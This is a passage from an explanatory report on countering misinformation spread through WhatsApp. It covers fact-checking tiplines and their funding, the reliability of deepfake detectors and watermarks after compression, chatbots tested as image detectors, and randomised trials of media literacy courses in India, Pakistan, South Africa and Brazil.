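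Fact-checkers could run a better test with the queue they already have. If a team can finish only 15 of 100 items, it could sometimes choose at random which of two equally popular items to check, then, a week later, ask the people who sent each one what they believe. Any difference would be due to the fact-check. The survey would need to include true messages to measure whether people can tell true from false. Of the 196 claims that received a verdict in the 2021 study, 58 were true, so a user who assumed every doubtful message was false would often be wrong.

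Tiplines could do more good through users who pass answers on than by correcting the people who ask. In 2025, 143,631 people used tiplines that ran on Check. If one in ten of them, which is a guess, had posted a single answer in a group of 104 members, the median size in Uttar Pradesh, the answers could have reached nearly 1.5 million people. Researchers cited in the 2021 study found that WhatsApp users often reshared debunks from people close to them. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to answers from a tipline, since users have no personal relationship with it.

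Some organisations publish to followers without waiting for a question. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 27.7% of fact-checkers had started or greatly expanded a WhatsApp channel in 2025. A channel reaches people who would never submit anything, but they still have to choose to follow it.

### Which tiplines still run

In November 2021 WhatsApp listed 54 fact-checking organisations with accounts on the app. There is no equally clear worldwide count for 2026. According to Meedan's product page, *Check*, 58 tiplines used the software in 2025, in 34 languages and dialects and on WhatsApp, Messenger, Telegram, LINE and Viber. They averaged about 2,500 users each over the year.

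Some tiplines open only for an election. Checkpoint lasted four months, and Tsek.ph in the Philippines ran a Messenger tipline for the 2025 midterms. A person who saved a number during the last election may no longer get an answer. Other tiplines, such as India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, serve a special purpose.

WhatsApp names the 13 organisations it counted in the European Union in March 2026, including Correctiv and dpa in Germany, Maldita and Newtral in Spain, Ellinika Hoaxes in Greece and Polígrafo in Portugal. All 13 are listed under six countries, and none offers a service in languages such as Polish, Romanian or Hungarian. Speakers of minority languages in Sudan or Assam can expect much less service. WhatsApp reports no fall in the number of partners in its formal fact-checking programme.

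### What a tipline costs, and who pays

A small team can use the free WhatsApp Business app and answer by hand. It needs the WhatsApp Business Platform to connect software such as Check. Under WhatsApp's 2025 pricing rules, an organisation on the platform can reply free of charge for 24 hours after a user's last message. Later replies must use a WhatsApp-approved template and usually cost money, at a rate that depends on the country and message type. An organisation that takes three days to check a claim will therefore usually have to pay to send the result.

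These charges are small compared with salaries. At a hypothetical price of one cent per message, the 60 late replies in the earlier example would cost 60 cents a day, while the 15 fact-checks needed for them would keep several people busy. A surge of late replies might strain a tiny budget, but there would still be a queue even if messages were free.

Poynter, which houses the International Fact-Checking Network, has offered grants with Meta for work on WhatsApp against AI-generated misinformation. Organisations on the free app could get $20,000 and those on the paid platform $40,000. For about one in seven fact-checkers in the network's survey, the smaller grant would at least match a year's budget. But the grants last only six months, and people need to know that a tipline will be there next year.

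Meta's support has been shrinking for some time. *Meta Cuts Funding for Fact-Checking on WhatsApp as Elections Loom* (Huang and Varnham O'Regan, 2024) reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the company was reducing payments to news organisations that checked messages on WhatsApp. In the network's survey, 18.2% of organisations lost a partnership or funding agreement with a technology platform in 2025, and 38.3% cut staff. A tipline with fewer staff has a longer queue, even if its software keeps answering old questions.

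Many tiplines also depend on one supplier. In *Meta divests from information integrity*, a response to Meta's January 2025 announcement, Meedan says that since 2018 it has provided key infrastructure to most of Meta's fact-checking partners that run WhatsApp tiplines. Meedan relies largely on grants. Its *2025 in retrospect toward information equity together* thanks Sweden's development agency and several foundations for their support, and reports that cuts by the Trump administration hurt Meedan's partners. Meedan (2024) announced $500,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to improve Check's conversations with users with the help of large language models. It has since begun building Suwali, a chatbot that draws on a newsroom's own reporting.

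## Telling whether a recording is synthetic

When a tipline receives a voice note or video that matches nothing in its records, a fact-checker may have to work out whether AI made it. One technical method is to run detection software, which searches the file for traces that a generator left behind. The other is to check for provenance marks, which a camera or AI tool adds to a file to record where it came from. Messaging apps damage both kinds of evidence, and most detectors do badly on files that have been through several apps.

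### How a detector reaches a verdict

Developers train a detector on thousands of real and synthetic files until it can separate them by measurable features. The detector then gives each new file a score, and someone sets the threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real files.

Some detectors measure fine pixel patterns that generators leave when they build a picture from noise. Others measure how a scene changes from frame to frame. Several recent ones use the kind of AI model behind chatbots, which can interpret a picture and pick out errors such as a shadow that falls the wrong way.

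A detector can also learn to rely on cues unrelated to forgery. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called Skyra, which receives a video's frames and their timestamps. One version caught 33.8% of a generator's fakes when the clips varied in length, but 96.4% when they all lasted about five seconds. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers, Skyra's higher detection rate on five-second fakes almost disappeared. A plausible reason is that a length of exactly five seconds was correlated with the real-or-fake label in the released training data.

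### What compression does to the traces

Messaging apps compress videos by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice, but that detail holds many of the traces that show a video is synthetic. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how six platforms compress real uploads. Of the four that used the same video format, WhatsApp had the lowest quality setting. The researchers then ran 18 detectors on 10,000 clips, about 70% of them AI-made or AI-altered, after one to 20 rounds of simulated compression.

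When each of the 18 detectors was set to wrongly flag 1% of real videos, the best, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes, and 16 caught 4% or less.

The researchers tested four detectors on the same clips before and after compression to isolate its effect. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real video, so guessing gives 0.5. WaveRep fell from 0.93 to about 0.5 within five rounds of compression. D3 stayed near 0.69 throughout, but at its usual threshold it flagged 44% of real videos as fake. Its false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on real videos with camera faults, such as autofocus that keeps readjusting or grainy low light, than on ordinary footage. These faults are common in phone videos, so D3 would often flag a witness's genuine recording as fake.

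The test may be harsher than a typical WhatsApp forward. A clip filmed and shared only on WhatsApp probably goes through fewer rounds of compression than one that travels from TikTok to X to a family group. But 40% of the clips in the test had only one round, and some detectors already performed worse on clips from newer generators before any compression. When Liang and colleagues also simulated sharing on social media, the average catch rate of detectors built on chatbot-style models fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

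In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 still images to Telegram, Facebook and X, downloaded them again and compared the results of six detectors. NPR, which relies on relations between neighbouring pixels, caught all the test images from Stable Diffusion XL before sharing but only 32% after they had been through Telegram. CLIP-D, which builds on a model pretrained on a huge collection of pictures, caught all of them both times. It also caught 98% of images from FLUX.1, a generator missing from its training data, both before and after Telegram. Some detectors can therefore still identify synthetic images after they have been shared once through an app, at least for images from generators of that period.

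Compression can also make real photographs look fake. A detector called MISLNet wrongly flagged 1% of one set of real portraits before they were sent through Telegram and 21% afterwards. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) offers an explanation. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, and the marks this leaves can resemble traces of forgery.

### Noisy audio, smaller languages and darker skin

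WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious recordings from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases it analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality and unrepresentative training data. The forensic experts have better tools than most fact-checkers, so a small newsroom would probably fail more often.

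*TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), written by WITNESS staff, describes some of these cases. Loud music covered the traces in a recording said to be of Georgia's president, and overlapping voices made it harder to analyze an alleged call between an Indian politician and a YouTuber. Detectors also failed on a walkie-talkie conversation from the war in Sudan, because radio sound differs from the speech in their training data.

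Re-recording a fake can also hide it from detectors. *AUDDT* (2025) reports that one detector averaged 70.7% accuracy on sets of fake speech, but only 8.7% on a set of replay attacks, in which someone plays audio through a loudspeaker and records it again. A person who plays a voice note on one phone and records it on another does much the same thing, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone.

Audio detectors tend to do worse on languages with less training data, but the gap varies by system. *AT-ADD* (2026) compared detectors on 58 languages, using a score that gives equal weight to real and fake clips. The five best systems averaged 81.7% on languages with fewer than 100 training clips and 86.8% on those with at least 1,000. The gap was under two percentage points for the best system.

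*DeepFense* (2026) found that the choice of software could matter more than the language. It measured each detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it missed equalled the share of real clips it wrongly flagged. For Swahili, the error rate was about 15% with one family of speech models and 2% with two others. With different training data, German was the hardest language for every system, with error rates of 29% to 36%. Adapting a model to a language does not necessarily make it better at detecting fakes in that language. In *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026), an audio model adapted to South-East Asian languages did worse than a general one.

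These tests cover languages for which researchers could collect clips. In one Sudanese case, WITNESS's experts struggled because their tool could not process the local language.

The evidence is weaker for darker-skinned faces. According to anlen and Wojciak, dark skin and heavy compression together hindered the analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. Experts who examined the training data of popular detectors found mostly white faces, and said that the tools were more likely to label videos of non-white people as fake. These observations come from casework and don't measure error rates. Many tests of detectors also use mostly white faces. Dell'Anna and colleagues took 70,000 of their 100,000 real images from a collection in which nearly 70% of the people are white and 4.2% are Black, so their results are weak evidence of how often detectors wrongly flag Black people's photographs.

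### Signed metadata and hidden watermarks

With provenance marks, checkers don't have to guess from traces in a recording how it was made. The best-known standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Wersényi and Koech (2026) describe it in *Content Credentials* as an open framework that covers capture, processing, delivery and verification. A camera or AI tool that supports C2PA attaches a record of how it made the file and signs the record with a secret key. Software can then check whether anyone has altered the file or the record since.

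*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signed record of a picture's history can be authentic and still omit an event that matters. The record is also easy to lose because it sits beside the picture in the file. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on its watermark, notes that metadata often disappears by accident and that anyone can remove it. Taking a screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the old record.

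SynthID instead changes the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see but readable by Google's software. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), such watermarks survive recompression, format conversion and the loss of metadata, and weaken only when processing badly disrupts the part of the signal that holds them. Other researchers have found SynthID more fragile under ordinary edits. A forger can also have a second AI model redraw the picture, which may remove the watermark with little visible change.

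| What happens to the file | Detector | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app compresses it | Often fails | Often lost | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot or re-records it | Often fails | Lost | May survive, depending on quality |
| An app strips the metadata | Unaffected | Lost | Survives |

Watermarks are becoming more useful as more companies add them. *OpenAI says it's getting serious about AI detection and labeling* (Weatherbed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's images now carry the SynthID watermark. Finding the mark is strong evidence that an AI tool made or edited a picture, but its absence proves little, because a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

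The marks also help only if someone checks for them, and platforms do so inconsistently. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, describes a March 2026 test by Indicator in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as synthetic, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

### What WhatsApp shows its users

In 2026 WhatsApp began introducing an AI label for channels. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* reports that administrators in certain countries must label images, videos and other media made or edited with any AI tool. They cannot remove the label after confirming it, and WhatsApp sometimes adds it automatically.

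The label depends mostly on honest administrators and applies to channel updates, so it doesn't help someone who receives a cloned voice note in a family group. Even with encryption, the receiving phone could check for a provenance mark after decrypting the file, as it already reads the forwarding counter. But the mark would have to stay in the file when it is sent. Adobe's *C2PA metadata* states that the provenance record stays with images that businesses send over WhatsApp through Adobe's marketing software, but a picture sent from phone to phone may not keep it.

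### Why most warnings can be false

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms, as do the players of the speech game. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of fakes and 90% of real files. If it checks 1,000 files, of which 10 are synthetic, it flags 9 fakes and 99 real files. That 1% share of fakes is close to the 1.1% estimated for images in Uttar Pradesh groups in 2024.

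| Per 1,000 files | 10 synthetic | 200 synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 9 | 180 |
| Real files flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Flags that are correct | 8% | 69% |
| Fakes missed | 1 | 20 |

The general formula is:

correct flags = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of files that are synthetic, c is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of real files it flags. The first column approximates an app that scans everything in a group, where the software is a nuisance, and the second approximates a fact-checker who examines only suspicious items, where the same software is quite useful.

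Ninety percent is optimistic for compressed video. In the *Reality Perception Gap* test, WaveRep caught 14.1% of fakes (c = 0.141) and wrongly flagged 1% of real files (f = 0.01). At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 files were fake, it would flag about 28 fakes and 8 real files. About 78% of the flagged files would be fake, but the detector would miss 172 fakes. Among the files it passed, 18% would still be fake, compared with 20% before the check, so a pass is very weak evidence that a file is real.

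### Asking a chatbot about a picture

Most people can get to a general chatbot more easily than a forensic tool. *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 30 real and 70 fake images. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, did best, classifying 78 of the 100 images correctly, but it consistently mistook vintage-style fakes for real photographs. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 27 of the 30 real images but only 16 of the 70 fakes, because it called most images real.

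Newer models are better at detecting synthetic faces. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six models on 50 real portraits and 350 synthetic ones from seven generators. GPT-5.2 averaged 78.8%, Gemini 3 69.5% and the older GPT-4o 58.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o scored lower than in the 2025 test, probably because the fakes were better. On portraits made by Gemini 3, the six models averaged 50.4%, no better than guessing. The images came straight from the generators, so compression had not made the task harder.

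Salamon and colleagues also checked whether Google's Gemini recognised the company's SynthID watermark. Gemini's accuracy was 10% lower on images with the watermark than on images from which they had tried to remove it, so it does not seem to have used the watermark. They suggest that SynthID may hide some visible flaws. However, they tried to remove the watermark by passing the images through another generator, which may have added flaws.

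Video is much harder. On the crisis videos that Liang and colleagues collected, GPT-5.5 called nearly every clip real, recognising over 99% of the real ones but catching only 2.9% to 4.4% of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best general model, with about 63% accuracy when real and fake clips count equally. Both results are from 2026, when a chatbot's verdict on a video was weak evidence, though newer models may have improved.

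### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit shows how a newsroom can use imperfect detectors sensibly. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian coalition, set up the unit with support from Meta, and the unit's WhatsApp tipline opened in March 2024. According to Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024), people can forward voice notes and videos to the tipline and get an assessment of whether the recordings contain AI-generated content.

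According to the World Economic Forum (2024), a bot takes the submission in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu, and the unit's staff review the recording themselves. If they suspect AI, they run it through several detectors, some free and some from partners. When at least three tools indicate AI, the unit sends the recording to outside forensic experts. It then publishes a report, sends it to the person who asked, and shares its analysis with 12 media organisations that work in several Indian languages.

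Requiring three tools to agree cuts false alarms. Suppose the unit used exactly three, each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated. All three would flag a given fake 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) but a given real file only once in 1,000. In a batch of 1,000 files with 10 fakes, all three would flag about seven fakes and one real file, while a single tool would flag nine fakes and 99 real files. In practice the mistakes are related, because the tools may share training data and the same compression can mislead them all. Under this rule, a fake that fools most of the tools may also never reach the experts.

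Singh (2024) reports in *How is WhatsApp's tipline helping combat deepfakes in India* that the tipline had received hundreds of messages by the end of May 2024. That is a small number for a national election. The 2019 tipline received far more, but its total covered every kind of claim. MobiGyaan reports that what the unit found included videos in which AI had matched a speaker's lips to new words.

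Published figures on how long a case takes and what share of submissions prove synthetic would help outsiders judge the model, but they are hard to find. An analysis by outside experts probably arrives after the few hours in which many people ask about a rumour. How far anyone can trust the tools' first warning depends on the share of submissions that are synthetic, which is probably well above 1% on a tipline for suspected fakes.

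The unit sometimes has to confirm that a recording is real, which is harder than finding a fake. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a genuine video of his own speech as a deepfake, WITNESS's experts concluded that it was authentic but found it difficult to produce evidence, because a very good fake would also show no traces of fakery.

### A real video with a false caption

AI detectors and watermark checks will not catch real footage of a 2019 flood captioned "our town this morning", because no AI was involved. Signed metadata could show that the caption is false if the camera recorded the date and the record survived, but old footage rarely has signed metadata. A fact-checker has to find the original video or call someone in the town.

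A synthetic recording can also be truthful. If a candidate uses AI to dub a speech into Tamil and the translation is accurate, the recording doesn't mislead anyone about what the candidate said. A detector may correctly flag it as AI-made, but a group member would be wrong to take that to mean it is false.

Fact-checkers' totals for 2025 suggest that old footage passed off as new, such as a video of a past flood, is more common than synthetic media. A tipline that replies only "we found no signs of AI" could make matters worse, because the person who asked may post the reply in the group as proof that the town is flooded now.

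## Literacy training and regular fact-checks

A tipline or a detector is useful only to someone who already doubts a message. Literacy training aims to teach people how to recognise falsehoods before they encounter any, through a list of tips, a video, a game or a school course. Fact-checkers can also send their work to subscribers every week or two, hoping that reading many fact-checks will teach them to judge new claims themselves.

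Researchers have tested both literacy training and regular fact-checks in randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives them. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) reviews nine such trials of media literacy training in the Global South and concludes that the training works in some cases but not all.

### How researchers score a lesson

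After the lesson, researchers usually show people a mix of true and false items and ask how accurate each one seems. They then calculate discernment, which is the average accuracy rating for the true items minus the average for the false ones.

The table compares two invented lessons that both halve belief in false items.

| | Believe true items | Believe false items | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
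| No lesson | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Lesson A | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
| Lesson B | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

The two lessons would score the same in a trial that tested only false items, even though lesson B only made people more suspicious, and they now reject half of what is true.

Even lesson A has a drawback that the discernment score doesn't reflect, because the score gives true and false items equal weight, while most messages in a group are true or harmless. If a member receives 900 true messages and 100 false ones, lesson A stops her from believing 20 of the false ones but makes her doubt 45 true ones she would otherwise have believed. That may still be worthwhile if the false messages are about child kidnappers and the true ones are about cricket.

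Suspicion is a predictable side effect of training. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* explains it with the theory that people assume by default that others are telling the truth. This habit makes them better at recognising true messages than false ones. A warning weakens the habit, so they catch more false messages but also reject more true ones. An American trial found this effect, reported in *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News*.

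Most trials report changes in standard deviations (SD). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and a gain of 0.3 SD moves them to the 62nd. Trials use different test items, so small differences between their figures mean little.

It is also unclear whether people lack the skill that training teaches. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, reports that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news and were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. It suggests that working on people's motivation may achieve more than teaching them to spot fakes. However, the studies it covers asked people to judge each item, which people don't normally do in a family chat. The average may also hide places where people lack the skill. In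 a trial in rural Bihar, one of India's poorest states, 55% of the students who had no training believed that exorcism can cure snake bites.

### Short lessons

The most widely seen literacy lesson is probably Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News", which the company showed to users in 14 countries in 2017. One tip is to be sceptical of shocking headlines. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested ten of the tips on a representative American sample and six on two Indian samples in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. They compared false headlines with headlines from mainstream outlets.

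In the United States, after people read media literacy tips, the share who believed a false headline fell from 32% to 24%, and the share who believed a mainstream one fell from 57% to 55%. Discernment between the two rose by 26.5%. Belief in false headlines fell four times as much as belief in mainstream ones, so the tips prevent more mistakes than they cause only if more than a fifth of the headlines a person sees are false. About three weeks later, a third of the gain in discernment remained.

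The first Indian sample was well educated and took the survey online. Their discernment between false and mainstream headlines rose by about 17%, but much of the effect was greater suspicion of headlines in general. On a four-point scale, belief in false headlines fell by 0.126 and belief in mainstream ones by 0.071. With drops of that size, more than a third of the headlines would have to be false for the tips to do more good than harm. The gain in discernment was no longer detectable at the second survey.

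The second Indian sample represented a largely rural area in the north, where far fewer people used social media. Interviewers presented the tips face to face, and Guess and colleagues found no effect on belief in either kind of headline. People may not have absorbed the tips. Even in the educated online sample, only 28% of people answered every question about the tips correctly, compared with about two-thirds of the Americans.

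*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested a longer lesson in a trial of 1,224 people in Bihar during India's 2019 election. Trainers led hour-long discussions in people's homes, encouraging them to verify information and giving them tools to do it. On average, this training also failed to improve people's ability to identify misinformation, and it backfired among partisans who saw false stories that suited their side. One possible reason is that a lesson in finding faults gives people better arguments against stories they dislike, but no reason to doubt the ones they like.

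In Pakistan, a lesson of a few minutes worked better when it included personal feedback. Ali and Qazi (2021), in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, studied city residents who had little experience of digital technology. A general video about misinformation had no significant effect. Adding feedback on how each person had dealt with fake news in the past improved their ability to identify it by 0.14 standard deviations. People who hear that false news fools many people can assume that it fools only others, but this is harder to believe after seeing their own mistakes.

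These results conflict with the claim in *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) that every earlier media literacy trial in the Global South found no effect. The paper itself cites gains of 0.11 SD for the online tips in India and 0.12 to 0.15 SD for a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire. It also mentions a six-week course in Nigeria with positive results, although its sample size and compliance problems make that trial hard to trust. The record before 2025 was weak and patchy, which is closer to Democratic Erosion's summary.

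### Prebunking

Prebunking, or inoculation, shows people a weakened example of a manipulation technique so that they will recognise the technique later. A lesson might show how a post uses fear to discourage questions. Prebunking does not require knowing which rumour will come next, so it would be attractive for languages with few fact-checkers.

The Indian results are discouraging. Amar and colleagues report that Harjani and colleagues (2023) adapted a prebunking lesson for offline use in India and found no effect. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) found no evidence that Bad News, an online game in which players pose as producers of fake news, helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones. Their analysis separates this ability from a general readiness to call things false, which a count of rejected falsehoods cannot do.

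### A four-month course in village libraries

The strongest result for any kind of training comes from the second Bihar trial, by Amar and colleagues. They worked with Jeevika, a state government agency, which offered the course as an official programme with a certificate. After families in 583 villages agreed that a child would take part, the researchers randomly assigned each village to lessons on either misinformation or conversational English. The trial began with 13,592 students aged 13 to 18.

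Between November 2023 and March 2024, the students had four 90-minute classes in village libraries, with homework and printed summaries to take home. The first class covered what misinformation is and the harm it does. The second covered bias, including the students' own. In the third, they learned to judge sources, search for the origin of a picture and look for WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label. The fourth included a role play in which one student played a parent repeating a false health claim at dinner and another played the child, who had to respond.

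On average, students attended three of the four classes, or about four and a half hours of teaching. A few weeks after the course, interviewers read them eight health claims, only two of which had come up in class. Discernment was 0.32 SD higher among students from the villages with misinformation lessons. The course also improved their choices about what to share, their judgement of sources and their attitudes to medicine, each by 0.21 SD. The results include students who skipped classes, so the effect on those who attended was probably larger.

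The true claims were easy, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and nearly all the students already believed them. Discernment scores can therefore rise when students become more skeptical of every claim but no better at telling true from false. Suppose that each student believes a claim if it seems plausible enough to pass a personal threshold, and that plausibility varies among students along a bell curve. If 95% believe a true claim and 55% a false one, and a course merely raises everyone's threshold by 0.3 SD, belief in the true claim falls to 91% and belief in the false one to 43%. Discernment, the gap between the two, rises from 40 to 48 points.

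The follow-up makes a general rise in suspicion an unlikely explanation. In the invented example, belief falls by similar amounts for the true claim (about 0.18 SD) and the false one (0.24 SD). Four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the students and tested them again. Belief in false health claims was 0.33 SD lower among the trained students, while belief in true ones was only 0.06 SD lower, which could be due to chance. For political stories, the figures were 0.31 SD for false stories and 0.01 SD for true ones.

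The most impressive result is that discernment on political stories was 0.31 SD higher, about as large as the effect on health claims. These stories had spread during the 2024 election, after the course had ended, and the teachers had avoided politics because of the partnership with the government. The students had apparently learned something more general than which cures were false.

The researchers also interviewed a parent or guardian of each student in the follow-up. Those whose children had taken the misinformation course scored 0.27 SD higher on health claims, though they had attended no classes. Homework and handouts could explain some of this, but it is surprising that the difference was as large as the students' own gain on health claims, which was 0.26 SD at that point. Only 11.5% of the students had owned a phone at the start, so many parents and children probably took the survey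 on the same phone, and one may have overheard the other's answers.

The same lack of phones limits what the trial shows about closed groups. Only 19% of the students used the internet, so few could have been judging chat messages. The test used plain statements, with no pictures, voice notes or familiar senders.

### What the Bihar course cost

Amar and colleagues estimate the full cost of the course at $4.84 per student. They estimate it would cost under $1 per student if existing public school teachers taught it and the one-time development cost were excluded.

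The trial did not test the cheaper version, which remains a forecast. The researchers avoided public school teachers, who were often overworked or absent. Their partner, the media literacy organisation DataLEADS, chose 50 teachers from 400 applicants, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, and trained them for two days. A different organisation recruited the English teachers, so some of the measured effect may come from better teaching. Amar and colleagues suggest that the course may have worked partly because good, lively teaching is rare in rural Bihar, and they warn against assuming that it would work in ordinary schools elsewhere.

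### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

Adults are harder to gather in a classroom, but many look at WhatsApp every day. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) worked with the fact-checking organisation Africa Check to test whether a regular supply of fact-checks could substitute for a course. They enrolled 8,947 South Africans, recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2020 and 2021. The participants were 28 years old on average, mostly lived in cities, and had more schooling than the general population.

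Every two weeks for six months, Africa Check sent three fact-checks over WhatsApp, or about 39 in all. Participants got them in one of four formats, and a comparison group got none:

- a text message with a one-sentence verdict on each claim and a link to the article
- a podcast of six to eight minutes, in which two hosts explained how they had checked the claims
- a shorter podcast of four to six minutes
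- the long podcast with added remarks about how fear and concern for loved ones can lead people to believe a falsehood

The researchers also gave people a financial incentive to pay attention to the fact-checks. Of those who got fact-checks, 83% received monthly quizzes about them and earned more if they answered most questions correctly. The other 17% got quizzes about popular culture, as did the comparison group.

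At the end, participants judged four new stories, two true and two false, that Africa Check had not covered. Discernment was 0.06 SD higher among those given quizzes about the fact-checks. This gain came mostly from doubting the false stories, and belief in the true ones did not change consistently. The quizzed participants were also 0.11 SD more sceptical of four well-known conspiracy theories.

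The formats included in this average had different effects. J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*, a summary by a research network that runs trials on poverty, reports gains of 0.12 SD for the text messages and 0.14 SD for the podcast with sympathetic remarks, but no significant effect for the two plain podcasts. A text takes seconds to read and gives the verdict at once. Including the verdict in the message also mattered because people clicked only about 11% of the links, which is consistent with the high price of mobile data.

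People who got fact-checks but no quizzes about them hardly improved. They are the closest match to ordinary subscribers, whom nobody pays to read. Participants earned an average of 155 rand ($9.74) over the whole trial, including payments for surveys. That is about twice the full cost per student of the Bihar course, although a real service would not have to pay for surveys. The payments seemed to create some lasting interest. After six months, people who got the fact-check quizzes were 14 percentage points more likely to ask to keep receiving Africa Check's podcast.

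Nearly half of the participants did not complete the final survey. The losses were similar across the groups, so they probably did not create a false effect, but the results describe people who stay with a programme for half a year. The trial also provides little evidence on how long the benefit lasts once the messages stop. Bowles (2022), in *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, registered a further study that would measure effects about nine months after the messages end.

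Participants got as much of their news from social media as before and did not check what they saw there any more often. They used Africa Check more for verification, but J-PAL reports that this partly replaced checking with traditional news outlets. Participants seem to have become better at judging false stories while still seeing just as many.

As a side effect, participants came to view the government slightly more favourably, by 0.06 SD. This could be a reasonable response to better information, since Africa Check had often debunked exaggerated claims of official corruption or incompetence. But members of a group that supports the opposition might see the shift as proof that fact-checkers work for the government.

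### Following a channel in Brazil

A WhatsApp channel is a cheaper way to deliver regular fact-checks. In *Do WhatsApp news channels help users navigate the information environment*, Mont’Alverne, Rossini and Kalogeropoulos (2026) asked 601 Brazilians in November and December 2024 to subscribe to either a regional news channel or a fact-checking channel, both run by Globo, the largest media group in Latin America.

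Belief in misinformation and trust in the media did not change, but people felt less worn out by the news and engaged more with news on WhatsApp.

The Brazilian trial was too small to rule out a benefit like the one in South Africa. Even with two equal groups of 300, its margin of error would have been about 0.16 SD either way, and it could have reliably detected only effects of roughly 0.23 SD or more. An effect of 0.06 SD would have been too small to detect. The trial was also shorter. Its result is best read as evidence against a large, quick improvement, which few people would have expected from a news feed.

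### Why some lessons worked

| Lesson | Dose | Gain in discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Written tips, online in India | A few minutes | 0.11 SD, gone at the second survey |
| Written tips, rural north India | A few minutes, in person | None found |
| Video, Pakistan | Three minutes | None found |
| Video with personal feedback, Pakistan | Three minutes plus feedback | 0.14 SD (identifying fake news) |
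| Home visit, Bihar | One hour | None found |
| Library course, Bihar | Six hours over 14 weeks | 0.32 SD, then 0.26 SD after four months |
| Fact-checks with paid quizzes, South Africa | Six months | 0.06 SD |

The longest course had the largest effect, and Amar and colleagues conclude that earlier efforts lacked repeated teaching over months. They may be right, but teaching time does not explain the other results in the table. An hour of teaching at home had no effect in Bihar, while a few minutes with personal feedback helped in Pakistan.

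The two Bihar trials differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why only the second worked. The first taught adults at home for an hour during an election. The second taught teenagers about health in a group for months, with selected teachers and the backing of a government agency that families trusted. Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain the result.

Subject matter is probably not the full explanation, since the students also improved on political stories. Age isn't either, if the parents' gain is real. Amar and colleagues found no sign that a family's party loyalty made the course less effective, which would contradict the backlash that Badrinathan saw among partisans. But they could not ask students about politics, so they estimated each household's party from what local leaders said about how its caste had voted. Such a rough measure could easily miss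 a real difference.

The researchers also looked at whether students who attended more classes learned more. Students seemed to need at least two classes for any effect, and three for an effect on most outcomes. However, students chose whether to come back, and keen students might have improved more anyway. The researchers could not afford a fair test, which would have assigned some villages to two classes and others to four.

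The firmest conclusions come from trials that randomly assigned people to different versions of the same program. In Pakistan, training had a modest effect with personal feedback and no detectable effect without it. In South Africa, paying people for their attention made a similar difference, and a short text worked better than a plain podcast. All three findings suggest that many lessons fail because people do not take them in. Trusted teachers, certificates and classmates could help for the same reason, but no trial covered here has tested each of them separately.

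### Lessons about synthetic media

The Bihar course mentioned doctored images on WhatsApp, but neither it nor the South African trial tested whether people could recognise synthetic media. The best evidence on that comes from *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), in which Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel gave 1,200 Americans one of five short lessons or none, then asked them to judge 15 images as real or AI-made. The lessons were written tips about flaws such as inconsistent lighting or impossible anatomy, the same tips with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI generates images.

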